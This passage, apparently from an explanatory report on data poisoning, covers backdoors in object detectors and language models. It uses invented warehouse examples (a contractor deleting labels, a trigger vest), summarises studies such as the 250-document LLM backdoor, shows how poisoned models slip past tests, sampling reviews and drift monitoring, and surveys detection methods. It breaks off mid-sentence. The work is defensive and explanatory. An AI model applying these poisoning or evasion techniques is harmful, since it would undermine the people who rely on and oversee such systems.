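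A firm that uses a 2026 detector cannot estimate its risk from any one of these tables. Given the same data, the four detectors in the traffic-sign test missed between 0.5% and 70% of the real triggers. Newer detectors still learn from the absence of a box, so there is no reason to assume they are immune, but the firm would have to measure the attack's success rate on its own model.

### Counting, anomaly detection and written descriptions

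The success rates above don't apply to camera systems without an object detector, but the way these systems are trained gives some idea of how poisoning could work. The examples below are invented.

Models that count people in dense crowds often estimate the number of people per pixel and add up the estimates, because boxes drawn around each person would overlap too much. Annotators label the training images by marking each head with a dot. If the model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the label, the best estimate for scenes it can't distinguish is the average of their labels. An annotator who deletes a fifth of the dots at random would therefore lower the estimate for a crowd of 200 to about 160, and a venue that closes its doors at 180 people would let too many in. If the annotator deletes dots only from the fullest pictures, the model could still count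 correctly on quiet days.

Video anomaly detection models are usually trained on footage of normal activity. A common type learns to predict the next frame, and the system raises an alarm when the real frame differs too much from the prediction. There may be no labels to falsify, so an attacker poisons the training data by getting the wrong activity into the normal footage. Someone who climbs the same fence every evening while the firm collects this footage could teach the model to predict the climb. The industrial detector that retrained on its own sensor readings had the same weakness. The attacker needs no access to files, but anyone who reviews the recordings could notice the climber.

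A vision-language model takes an image and produces text, such as "Two people are unloading a van at the north door." A company might fine-tune one on its own frames and descriptions written by staff, so that guards can search the footage by typing a question. Training raises the probability of each word in the description, given the image and the words before it. A poisoned example could pair a frame showing a person and a parked van with the description "A van is parked at the north door." Reviewers would find this harder to spot than a missing box, because the sentence is true and no description mentions everything. If the model learned to leave out people with a certain trigger, a guard who searched for people at the north door would not find those frames.

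Such a model has usually been trained on a vast number of pictures of people before the company fine-tunes it. Finding out whether a few hundred incomplete descriptions would outweigh that training would take separate experiments. The detector experiments can't show this, because these models learn from sentences rather than bounding boxes.

### The vest at the warehouse

The second main example of tampering at the warehouse, also invented, combines several of these elements. A labelling contractor wants a friend who works there to be able to cross the yard unseen at any gate. The friend wears an orange safety vest with a large black diamond on the front and back while the firm collects its training footage. The vest appears in 90 of the 18,000 training frames, or 0.5%, and the contractor leaves out the friend's box in all of them. Everyone else keeps their box, including people in plain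 orange vests.

Suppose plain orange vests appear in 810 other frames. Where the camera shows the diamond clearly, the model can separate the 90 figures without boxes from the 810 with them and give the diamond wearer a low score. Where the picture is too dark or the wearer is too far away, the model can't distinguish the diamond vest from a plain one. The best probability for such a figure, by the same simplified calculation as at Gate 7, is 810/900, or 0.9, which still triggers the alarm. The system would therefore miss the friend near the cameras but detect them at the far end of the yard.

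None of the experiments above shows that 90 frames would be enough. Ma and colleagues used 552 images and poisoned a share of the data more than seven times as large. With 1% of the data poisoned, the disappearance attacks by Chan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues worked on 37% and 44% of objects respectively. The attack would be easier in some ways at the warehouse, because the cameras don't move, the trigger is large, and the cameras that filmed it for training will film it again later. But Faster R-CNN might be unaffected by the missing boxes, as it mostly was with the T-shirt.

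The tampering is also easier to notice in the invented dataset than it would be in a real one. Every frame contains exactly one person, so anyone who counted the boxes would find 90 frames without a box. In a real dataset, those frames could pass for pictures of an empty yard, or for the kind of oversight that Luo and colleagues describe as common.

If the attack works, every gate still works for everyone except the friend in the vest. Even when the friend walks beside a colleague, the system still tracks and counts the colleague. The deleted boxes at Gate 7, by contrast, could make the detector miss anyone who used that gate, so a guard might eventually notice that the gate never raised an alarm.

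## How many altered examples are needed, and does more clean data help?

The size of an attack like the one with the vest can be measured by the number of poisoned examples, here 90, or by the poisoning rate, here 0.5% of the warehouse's 18,000 training frames. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned frames makes up a smaller share of it. The table compares an attacker who always alters 90 frames with one who always alters 0.5% of the dataset.

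| Training frames | Poisoning rate with 90 altered frames | Altered frames at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.5% | 90 |
| 180,000 | 0.05% | 900 |
| 1,800,000 | 0.005% | 9,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is altered, collecting more clean data makes the attacker's job harder. If it depends on the number of altered examples, poisoning a dataset of 1.8 million frames takes no more work than poisoning one of 18,000. Earlier studies of language models mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%.

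### 250 documents in a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including the largest, received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio that came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and ran each combination three times.

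Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger "<SUDO>", then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict:

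perplexity = exp( −[ ln p₁ + … + ln p_T ] / T )

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that a model gives to the T tokens in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that made the text noticeably worse.

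The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than 20.

One possible reason is that larger models see more clean text but also learn more from each example. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the usual amount of clean text for the two smaller models also made little difference. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the response, just as training on frames without an umbrella doesn't change a neuron that responds only to umbrellas.

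Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made the Pythia model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Concentrating those examples in fewer training steps made the attack less efficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

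Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters in this way, and they did not show that a backdoor planted at this stage survives the safety training that developers usually add later. In their small simulation of that training, the German backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia.

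### Fine-tuning on a company's own examples

The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to a company that adapts an existing language model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed them. For every poisoned example, the dataset also included a harmful request without those words, followed by a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack.

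In the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model answer in German after the trigger at least 80% of the time. One person could write that many in a day. The number stayed in that range whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so the poisoned share was 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

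The team also looked for a formula that fits the results. For Llama it was:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000. The required number barely increases because it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The formula is only an approximation. It cannot give a success rate above 86%, but one of the poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests. The researchers also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation.

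The number of altered examples needed is near-constant when the dataset grows and everything else stays the same. It can change with the training settings, so 250 documents or 90 examples will not necessarily be enough for every attack. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for an attack on agents, which are language models that operate other software. The backdoor made the model issue a hidden command. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, the attack never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it commonly did. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than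 their share of the data, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor in a small adapter, a set of extra weights that a company trains instead of changing the whole model. The backdoor worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the data, and almost always at 4.2%. This suggests that a few more examples can make an unreliable backdoor reliable, but because the experiment used a single dataset, it can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters.

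The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how complex the trigger is. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a trigger consisted of up to ten pieces of text that all had to appear in the input. The more pieces it had, the more poisoned examples the model needed to learn it. With nine pieces, the model had still not learned the trigger after 10,000 examples in some training runs, and with ten pieces, this happened in most runs. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore have to poison far more data.

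### What theory predicts

Two papers from September 2026 examine the same question mathematically. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the other class's label. In a picture, a stronger trigger would be more visible.

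If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between the classes, the attack's success depends on π × α². If training can also change the feature the neuron responds to, the neuron can learn to detect the trigger itself. Success then depends on π × α⁴, so strengthening the trigger helps the attacker much more.

Suppose the attacker poisons a fixed number of examples and the dataset grows a hundredfold, so that π falls to a hundredth of its value. The trigger must then be 10 times stronger (√100) to keep the first product constant, but only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100) to keep the second constant. In experiments on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks whose features were frozen.

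The paper presents this mechanism as consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models, but the mechanism does not fully explain that result. If the trigger's strength is fixed, as it is for a particular phrase or T-shirt, the product of strength and poisoning rate stays constant only if the rate does, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the data. The theory also describes a model that has finished learning from unlimited data, so it leaves out the number of training steps that include poisoned examples, which Souly and colleagues suspect is important.

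*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and in a type of two-layer network. The proof doesn't cover modern detectors, which have many more layers.

The other September paper concerns general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a language model becomes on clean text as the poisoning rate ε rises. In their training runs, the damage approximately followed a power law:

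damage ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. To explain such values, the researchers solved a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. They found two cases:

- **Ample clean data:** every feature appears in many clean examples, which dilute the poisoned ones.
- **Scarce clean data:** a feature appears in only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. Lowering the rate means that fewer features are hit, but each hit does just as much damage.

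In one version of the model, a is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth then reduces the damage to a tenth when data is ample, but only to about a third when it is scarce. A gate that supplies a handful of frames to a large dataset resembles the scarce-data case. This is only an analogy, since the calculation is for a form of linear regression, and Halder and colleagues describe its link to real language models as a hypothesis.

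### Why image results are harder to read

Research on image models mostly reports poisoning rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, tests a white square in the corner of pictures at 5%, 10% and 20%. *CIS-BA* reports that attack success rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off once that rate passed 0.9%, using YOLOv3 as the detector and people holding umbrellas over their heads as the trigger.

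Vision-language models have similar thresholds. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Three kinds of backdoor failed completely when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, but poisoning 1% was enough for a backdoor to work. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), triggers that performed poorly at 1% succeeded consistently at about 5%.

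These experiments changed the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate. The attack in the umbrella test could equally have needed a minimum number of umbrella pictures rather than 0.9% of the dataset. If so, the same attack on a dataset ten times as large would need to poison only 0.09% of it.

The same ambiguity affects text classifiers. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports almost complete attack success on film reviews at a poisoning rate of 1–2%. On a hate speech dataset, success rose from zero at 0.5% to only 60% at 10%. The difference may come from the subject matter, dataset size or both.

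Some earlier image experiments suggest that the number of altered images matters more than their share of the training data. The face recognition attack with sunglasses needed 57 images out of about 600,000, and an attack with false labels on CIFAR-10 worked with 75 out of 50,000. These numbers are close, but the shares differ by a factor of about 16. This is only a hint, because the experiments used different tasks, models and triggers.

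The T-shirt experiment suggests that variety can matter more than the number or proportion of poisoned images. Adding 50 poisoned images from darker and more distant scenes made the attack on YOLOv3 noticeably more reliable, while the poisoning rate rose only from about 3.5% to 3.8%. An attacker who can add only a fixed number of images would therefore do better to film the trigger in many conditions than to repeat one picture.

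Clean data may also help more with cameras than with text, because a phrase consists of the same tokens every time, while a vest looks different from 5 metres and from 50. At the far end of the yard, the model can't distinguish the diamond vest from a plain one, so ten times as many frames of plain vests would raise the wearer's score from 0.9 to 0.99. Near the camera, where the diamond is clear, the extra frames would make no difference.

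### Can a company outnumber the poison?

Joint guidance published by the NSA and its partners in May 2025 advises companies to add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, provided that there are only a few. The guidance bases this advice on a web page by OWASP, a software security organisation. In the results that Souly and colleagues published five months later, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, even though clean documents vastly outnumbered them.

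The advice can still work when the new data contradict the false labels. Suppose the warehouse doubles its training set by adding 18,000 correctly labelled frames from the same mix of cameras. The table applies the simplified Gate 7 calculation to three kinds of tampering and shows the probability the model assigns to an affected figure being a person.

| Tampering in the original frames | Before | After |
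|---|---|---|
| Boxes deleted at random in 60% of all frames | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Boxes deleted in 270 of the 360 Gate 7 frames | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Boxes deleted around the diamond vest, which is not in the new frames | 0 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the extra frames repair the first two faults. For general degradation, almost any representative clean data should help, which agrees with the power law Halder and colleagues found. At Gate 7, the new frames help only because 360 of them come from that gate. If they all came from other gates, the probability would stay at 0.25. Adding only 200 correctly labelled frames, all from Gate 7, would raise it above 0.5.

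The evidence suggests that adding more clean data, as advised, would do little against the vest backdoor. When Souly and colleagues used 100 times as much clean data in fine-tuning, the backdoor barely weakened. Only frames that show people in the diamond vest with boxes around them would contradict the false labels. The firm would need more than 90 such frames, but if it knew about the vest, it could simply correct the original labels.

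Extra clean data may even help an attacker. *SilentCall* reports that clean examples keep the backdoor conditional, and that the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

The guidance suggests data augmentation as one way to get more examples, but a firm that doesn't know which frames are poisoned will copy those too. Making ten versions of every frame would turn 90 vest frames into 900 and leave the poisoning rate at 0.5%. Augmentation can still disrupt a fragile trigger, as random flipping and cropping did with the pattern in one corner.

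The order of the data also matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and clean ones afterwards. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. Clean data that came first also gave some protection, since 20 poisoned examples at the end of training were then too few for the attack to work, though 100 were enough. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

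They also found that 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor to below 30%. These examples directly contradicted the unwanted behaviour, which the researchers knew in advance but a company usually would not. Training on trusted data last is still a reasonable precaution, but it may not remove a backdoor. In the earlier tests on image models, clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from a face recognition network but left one in a traffic-sign network almost intact.

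All these calculations assume that the extra data are clean. If the warehouse collects another 18,000 frames while the friend is still wearing the vest, and gives them to the same contractor, it may end up with 180 poisoned frames instead of 90, which is still 0.5% of the total. A larger dataset gives more poisoned examples to an insider who labels a fixed share of it, but not to an outsider who plants a fixed number of files. To keep the new frames clean, the firm would have to give them to someone else to label.

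## Why can a poisoned model pass the company's own tests?

A company usually decides whether to install a new model based on its score on the held-out test set. At the invented warehouse, deleting boxes at Gate 7 lowers that score only slightly, and leaving out the friend in the diamond vest may not change it at all.

### The overall score

The untampered detector finds 1,900 of the 2,000 people in the test frames (95%), including 38 at Gate 7. If the tampered detector misses everyone at that gate and works normally elsewhere, it finds 1,862 of the 2,000, or 93.1%.

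A firm testing its first model has no earlier score to compare with this, and 93.1% may look good enough. A firm with an earlier score has to allow for chance. If a model finds a share p of people, its score on n independent test frames typically varies by:

√( p × (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The drop of 1.9 points is nearly four times the variation the formula gives, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But frames from the same video look alike, so the real variation is larger than that. If the firm has also changed its training settings since the last version, it may blame the drop on that change.

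In the vest case, suppose the firm took its test frames from a week when the friend was on leave. No test frame shows the vest, so the model's score stays at 95%. If the firm had split all its frames at random, about ten test frames would show the vest. Missing the friend in all ten would lower the model's score by about half a percentage point, no more than the usual variation.

In the T-shirt experiment, Ma and colleagues report that YOLOv3's mean average precision over 20 classes was 86.19 without the backdoor and 86.14 with it. Some individual classes changed more, but these were unrelated to the trigger. On CenterNet, the score for potted plants fell from 54.7 to 50.0 while the score for people rose from 81.3 to 82.1, so a tester looking for a fault in these figures would have checked potted plants first.

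### False labels in the test set

If the contractor also labels the test frames and deletes the same share of boxes, 30 of the 40 people at Gate 7 disappear from the count. The model still finds 1,862 people, but now out of 1,970, so its score rises to 94.5%.

The false labels also lower the score of a model that works properly. An unpoisoned detector would find 28 or 29 of the 30 people without boxes, and the test would count each detection as a false alarm. A firm choosing between the two models might therefore prefer the poisoned one.

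Something similar happens with accidental errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets with an algorithm and asked five people to judge each flagged example. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned the systematic errors in the labels.

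Better labels can also change the score of an unchanged model. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel images from four standard collections. With the new labels, YOLOv8's average precision fell from 74.4 to 67.4 on Pascal VOC but rose from 38.1 to 44.4 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Both changes are larger than the 1.9 points at the warehouse.

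### Scores for each camera

Scoring each camera separately exposes the fault at Gate 7 much more clearly, unless the contractor has removed every box for that gate from the test set.

| Test labels at Gate 7 | People found, all cameras | People found, Gate 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 boxes intact | 1,862 of 2,000 (93.1%) | 0 of 40 |
| 30 boxes deleted | 1,862 of 1,970 (94.5%) | 0 of 10 |
| All 40 boxes deleted | 1,862 of 1,960 (95.0%) | No labelled people |

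If 30 of the 40 boxes are deleted, the model's score on the rest is 0 out of 10, which is still too poor to be chance. If all 40 are deleted, the overall score returns to 95% and Gate 7 has no score, so someone would have to notice that a busy gate apparently had no visitors.

Milder damage is harder to recognise. Suppose the detector finds only 34 of the 40 people at one gate. An untampered detector would do that badly at any given gate about 1.4% of the time. If the warehouse has 50 cameras with 40 test frames each, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does that badly by luck. A gate may also score poorly because of backlight or a dirty lens.

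Scoring each camera separately does not help with the vest, because the friend can wear it at any gate. Even if ten test frames showed the vest, they would be spread over several cameras and barely lower each score. The firm would have to group its test frames by clothing, with the diamond vest as its own category, and it has no reason to do that unless it already suspects the vest.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) links an attack's success on a group to the difference in loss between a clean model and one that misclassifies the group. A small difference probably makes an attack easier. If so, the most vulnerable groups may also be those whose misclassification changes the overall test results least.

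### Checking a sample by hand

The firm could also have someone look through some of the training frames. If a share q of the frames is tampered, the chance that a random sample of k frames contains none of them is:

(1 − q)^k

With 200 frames, this gives 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, for Gate 7 and 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, for the vest. To reduce the vest figure to 5%, the reviewer would need to check about 600 frames, which would take ten hours at one frame a minute.

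The table compares this check with two variations. It gives the chance that the reviewer finds none of the tampered frames.

| Check | Gate 7 | Vest |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random frames | 5% | 37% |
| 200 random frames, if the reviewer overlooks half of the missing boxes | 22% | 61% |
| Five random frames from each of 50 cameras | 0.1% | 29% |

Sampling every camera works well for Gate 7 because three-quarters of its frames lack a box. For the vest, it helps only by making the sample slightly larger.

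A missing box is easy to overlook. According to *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), a reviewer can check a wrong class or a badly placed box by looking at the existing annotation, but has to search the whole image to find a missing one. In the 2026 study, three annotators in turn searched each image for objects of a given class that the others had not marked. Experts who checked the results found that 3.8–11.6% of objects were still unmarked, depending on the collection.

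### Ordinary labelling errors

A reviewer who sees a person without a box has good reason to think the annotator simply missed them. The table shows how often annotators missed objects in the original labels of the four collections that Penquitt and colleagues examined. The middle column comes from expert checks of 500 or 600 images per collection and covers every visible object. The last column covers only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class at least 80% of annotators agreed on.

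| Collection | Visible objects without a box | Clear missing boxes, relative to original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 2.4% |

The 41.5% figure for KITTI, another collection of street scenes, is misleading as an error rate because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. The stricter count is a better guide for the warehouse. Even its lowest rate, 2.4%, is higher than the 1.5% of boxes deleted at Gate 7 and the 0.5% left out for the vest.

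At a rate of 2.4%, a sample of 200 frames with one person each would contain about five accidentally missing boxes. It would also contain about three tampered frames in the Gate 7 case, or one in the vest case. The reviewer might notice that three of the eight missing boxes came from the same camera, but a single vest frame among five ordinary mistakes would show no pattern.

Most ordinary omissions involve objects that are small, partly hidden or in a crowd, so a large person in full view without a box deserves more attention. But even by the stricter count, Pascal VOC has 761 clear omissions and COCO has 2,685.

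Error rates for whole-image labels also vary widely. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in 0.54% of the test labels in CIFAR-10 and 5.83% of those in ImageNet's validation set. Most of the reviewers agreed on the algorithm's suggested label for only about half of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. In the other cases, they disagreed, saw both objects or saw neither, so a label may look wrong because the picture is hard to label.

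### Drift or attack?

After installation, a company can monitor the model for changes over time. Data drift is a change in the data a working system receives, such as when staff start wearing winter coats. The NSA and its partners suggest in joint guidance that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

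The rule fits an intruder who deletes boxes across the whole site, but it provides only weak evidence either way. One of the guidance's examples of drift, a change of units from miles to kilometres, would alter the data overnight. New floodlights or a knocked camera could change the warehouse's images just as suddenly.

A backdoor may cause no visible change. The detector misses the vest from its first day, so the company has no earlier period of better results to compare with. Suppose people cross the yard 1,000 times a day and the friend accounts for four of those crossings. The detector then records about 946 crossings instead of 950, but the count typically varies by about seven through chance.

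At Gate 7, detections would stop abruptly if the tampered model replaced one that worked. Under the rule, this would correctly suggest an attack, although a faulty software update could have the same effect. Monitoring the images would not reveal the cause, because every picture from the gate is genuine and only the labels are false.

An attacker can also work slowly. Suppose the firm retrains its detector every month on new frames, and the contractor deletes 10% of the Gate 7 boxes in the first month, 20% in the second and so on. By the simplified calculation used earlier, the detector's confidence at the gate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, as it might if the lens were getting dirty. In the sixth month it reaches 0.4, below the alarm threshold of 0.5, and detections stop. Gradual tampering can therefore look like drift to someone tracking the confidence scores and like a sudden failure to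 someone tracking only the alarms.

Kravchik and colleagues used similarly gradual changes in their attack on industrial sensors. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most drift detectors assume changes in the data are unrelated to the model in use, whereas an attacker tailors changes to that model. Poisoned examples can also imitate a plausible new kind of data. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), they can then evade outlier filters and interfere with the detection of real drift.

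Changes that repeat regularly can also escape a drift detector. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, studied detectors that compare the latest stretch of data with an earlier one. If both stretches are a week long, a weekly pattern looks the same in each. For example, a contractor who tampers with one batch every Friday would cause no difference between weeks if the tampering began before monitoring did. In 500 simulated runs, comparing two neighbouring stretches usually missed a repeating change, but comparing new data with a fixed stretch of a different length detected it. The researchers caution that such hidden changes may be numerically unstable, and they did not test label tampering.

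### Proving intent

Finding the false labels does not show why someone made them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental flaws from their taxonomy and classify attacks partly by the attacker's goals, but a missing box looks the same in the data whether the annotator left it out by accident or on purpose.

Statistics can rule out some innocent explanations. An annotator who accidentally misses 2.4% of people would leave out about nine of the 360 boxes at Gate 7, so random slips cannot plausibly explain 270 missing boxes. But a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the labelling software could remove many boxes from one camera. Some labelling rules also allow boxes to be left out. KITTI's annotators left whole regions unlabelled on purpose, and COCO's could mark a crowd with a single annotation. The firm can check whether other people's labels from the same gate have the same gap. If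 only one contractor's labels have it, a software fault becomes less likely, but that contractor may still have misunderstood the task.

The vest looks more suspicious because the annotations include people in plain orange vests and leave out only the friend. The contractor could still claim to have thought the diamond marked someone testing the cameras who should not be labelled.

The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever changes the data sign each revision, and that companies keep a change log that nobody can edit. Such a log can show who deleted a box and when, but not why. In the Beijing case, Wang and the prosecutors disagreed about why he had deleted the files.

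The warehouse firm can correct its labels without knowing the contractor's motive. But it would need evidence from outside the dataset to show that the contractor meant to hide the friend, such as messages between them, a payment, or footage of the friend using the vest to get past the alarm.

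## How well do specialised methods find poisoned data or models?

Ordinary tests and label reviews can miss poisoning, because a poisoned model can score well and false labels can look like ordinary errors. Specialised methods look for other traces. Some search the training data for unusual examples, some search the finished model for a hidden trigger, and others check each input while the model is in use. Nearly all of them look for backdoors, so most would miss the deleted boxes at Gate 7, which involve no trigger. Scoring each camera separately is a better check in that case.

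### Unusual examples in the training data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced one of the earliest methods. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them "cat". A model can fit these labels only by using the trigger, so its internal features for these pictures tend to all differ in the same way from its features for real cats.

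The defender trains a model on all the data, including any poisoned examples, and then examines one class at a time. For every image x labelled "cat", they compute the features h(x), and then the average μ of those features. Next they find the direction v, of length 1, along which the features vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the table of differences h(x) − μ. Each image then gets an outlier score:

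outlier score = [ (h(x) − μ) · v ]²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

This works only if the poisoned images cause more variation than anything else in the class. If they make up a share ε of the class, and their average features lie a distance Δ from those of the clean images, they add ε × (1 − ε) × Δ² to the variance in that direction. In an invented example, the difference between day and night gives a variance of 4 in one direction, and clean images have a variance of 1 in the unrelated direction of the trigger. The poisoned images must add more than 3 to the variance in the trigger's direction before v points towards them.

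| Poisoned share of the class | Distance Δ needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 17.4 |
| 0.5% | 24.6 |

If the distance is smaller, v points from day pictures to night pictures instead. The defender would then discard genuine night pictures and keep the poisoned pictures, which could make the model worse in the dark.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also compare features within a class. They compress the features to a few dimensions and split the images into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. They expect poisoned images to separate from clean ones because the model gives them the same label for a different reason, such as recognising a trigger instead of a cat.

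But k-means always returns two groups, even when the data are clean, so the defender has to decide whether either group is poisoned. A very small group is suspicious. The defender can also train a new model without one group and see how it classifies the images in that group. If it classifies most of the images labelled "cat" as dogs, those labels are probably false. This check is less useful against clean-label backdoors, because their labels are true.

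Neither method is easy to apply to the vest example. Both examine the images that share a label, but the friend has no box, so counts as background. If the firm took 256 background regions from each of its 18,000 frames, it would have to search about 4.6 million regions, of which perhaps 90 would show the friend.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data on human preferences that developers use to make a language model helpful and safe. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple methods for finding anomalies in the data didn't prevent it. This result appears in the literature review of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

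### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A company that downloads a base model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can examine the model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier give the same answer for every picture. For each class t, it solves:

choose m and p to minimise the sum over clean images x of ℓ( f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t ) + λ × |m|

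Here p is a pattern and m is a mask that determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The loss ℓ is low when the model answers t for the covered image. |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

Such a pattern exists for every class, since covering a whole picture with a cat will make a classifier output "cat". A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so the pattern for that class can be much smaller. Suppose nine of a classifier's ten classes need patterns of 60 to 100 pixels, while the tenth needs only 9. The tenth class is then the likely target of a backdoor, and its pattern may resemble the trigger.

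Reese and colleagues write that methods like this depend on a small, consistent trigger. They work less well when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles normal content. They are also slow. Neural Cleanse, for example, runs a full search for every class. K-Arm, a method developed during TrojAI, works on one class at a time, usually the one whose pattern is small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older scanner.

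Clean models also cause false alarms, because some natural features are strong enough to act like triggers. If two people in a face recognition system differ only in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto the other's picture will change the answer. The Ex-Ray method tests for this by checking whether the reconstructed pattern changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If the features largely match, it treats the pattern as natural. Adding this test improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

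Even a correct reconstruction may not tell the company what to look for. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed triggers from an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With one team's reconstructions, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, fewer than expected from random guessing.

The comparison between classes would not work at the warehouse, because the detector there has only one class, "person", so there are no other pattern sizes to compare with.

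### Checking inputs while the model is in use

STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), checks each picture as it arrives. The defender blends the picture with several clean ones and runs the classifier on every blend. The content of an ordinary picture becomes harder to recognise, so the answers vary. A strong trigger overrides whatever else is in the blend, so the answer stays the same. The defender measures this by entropy, averaged over N blends:

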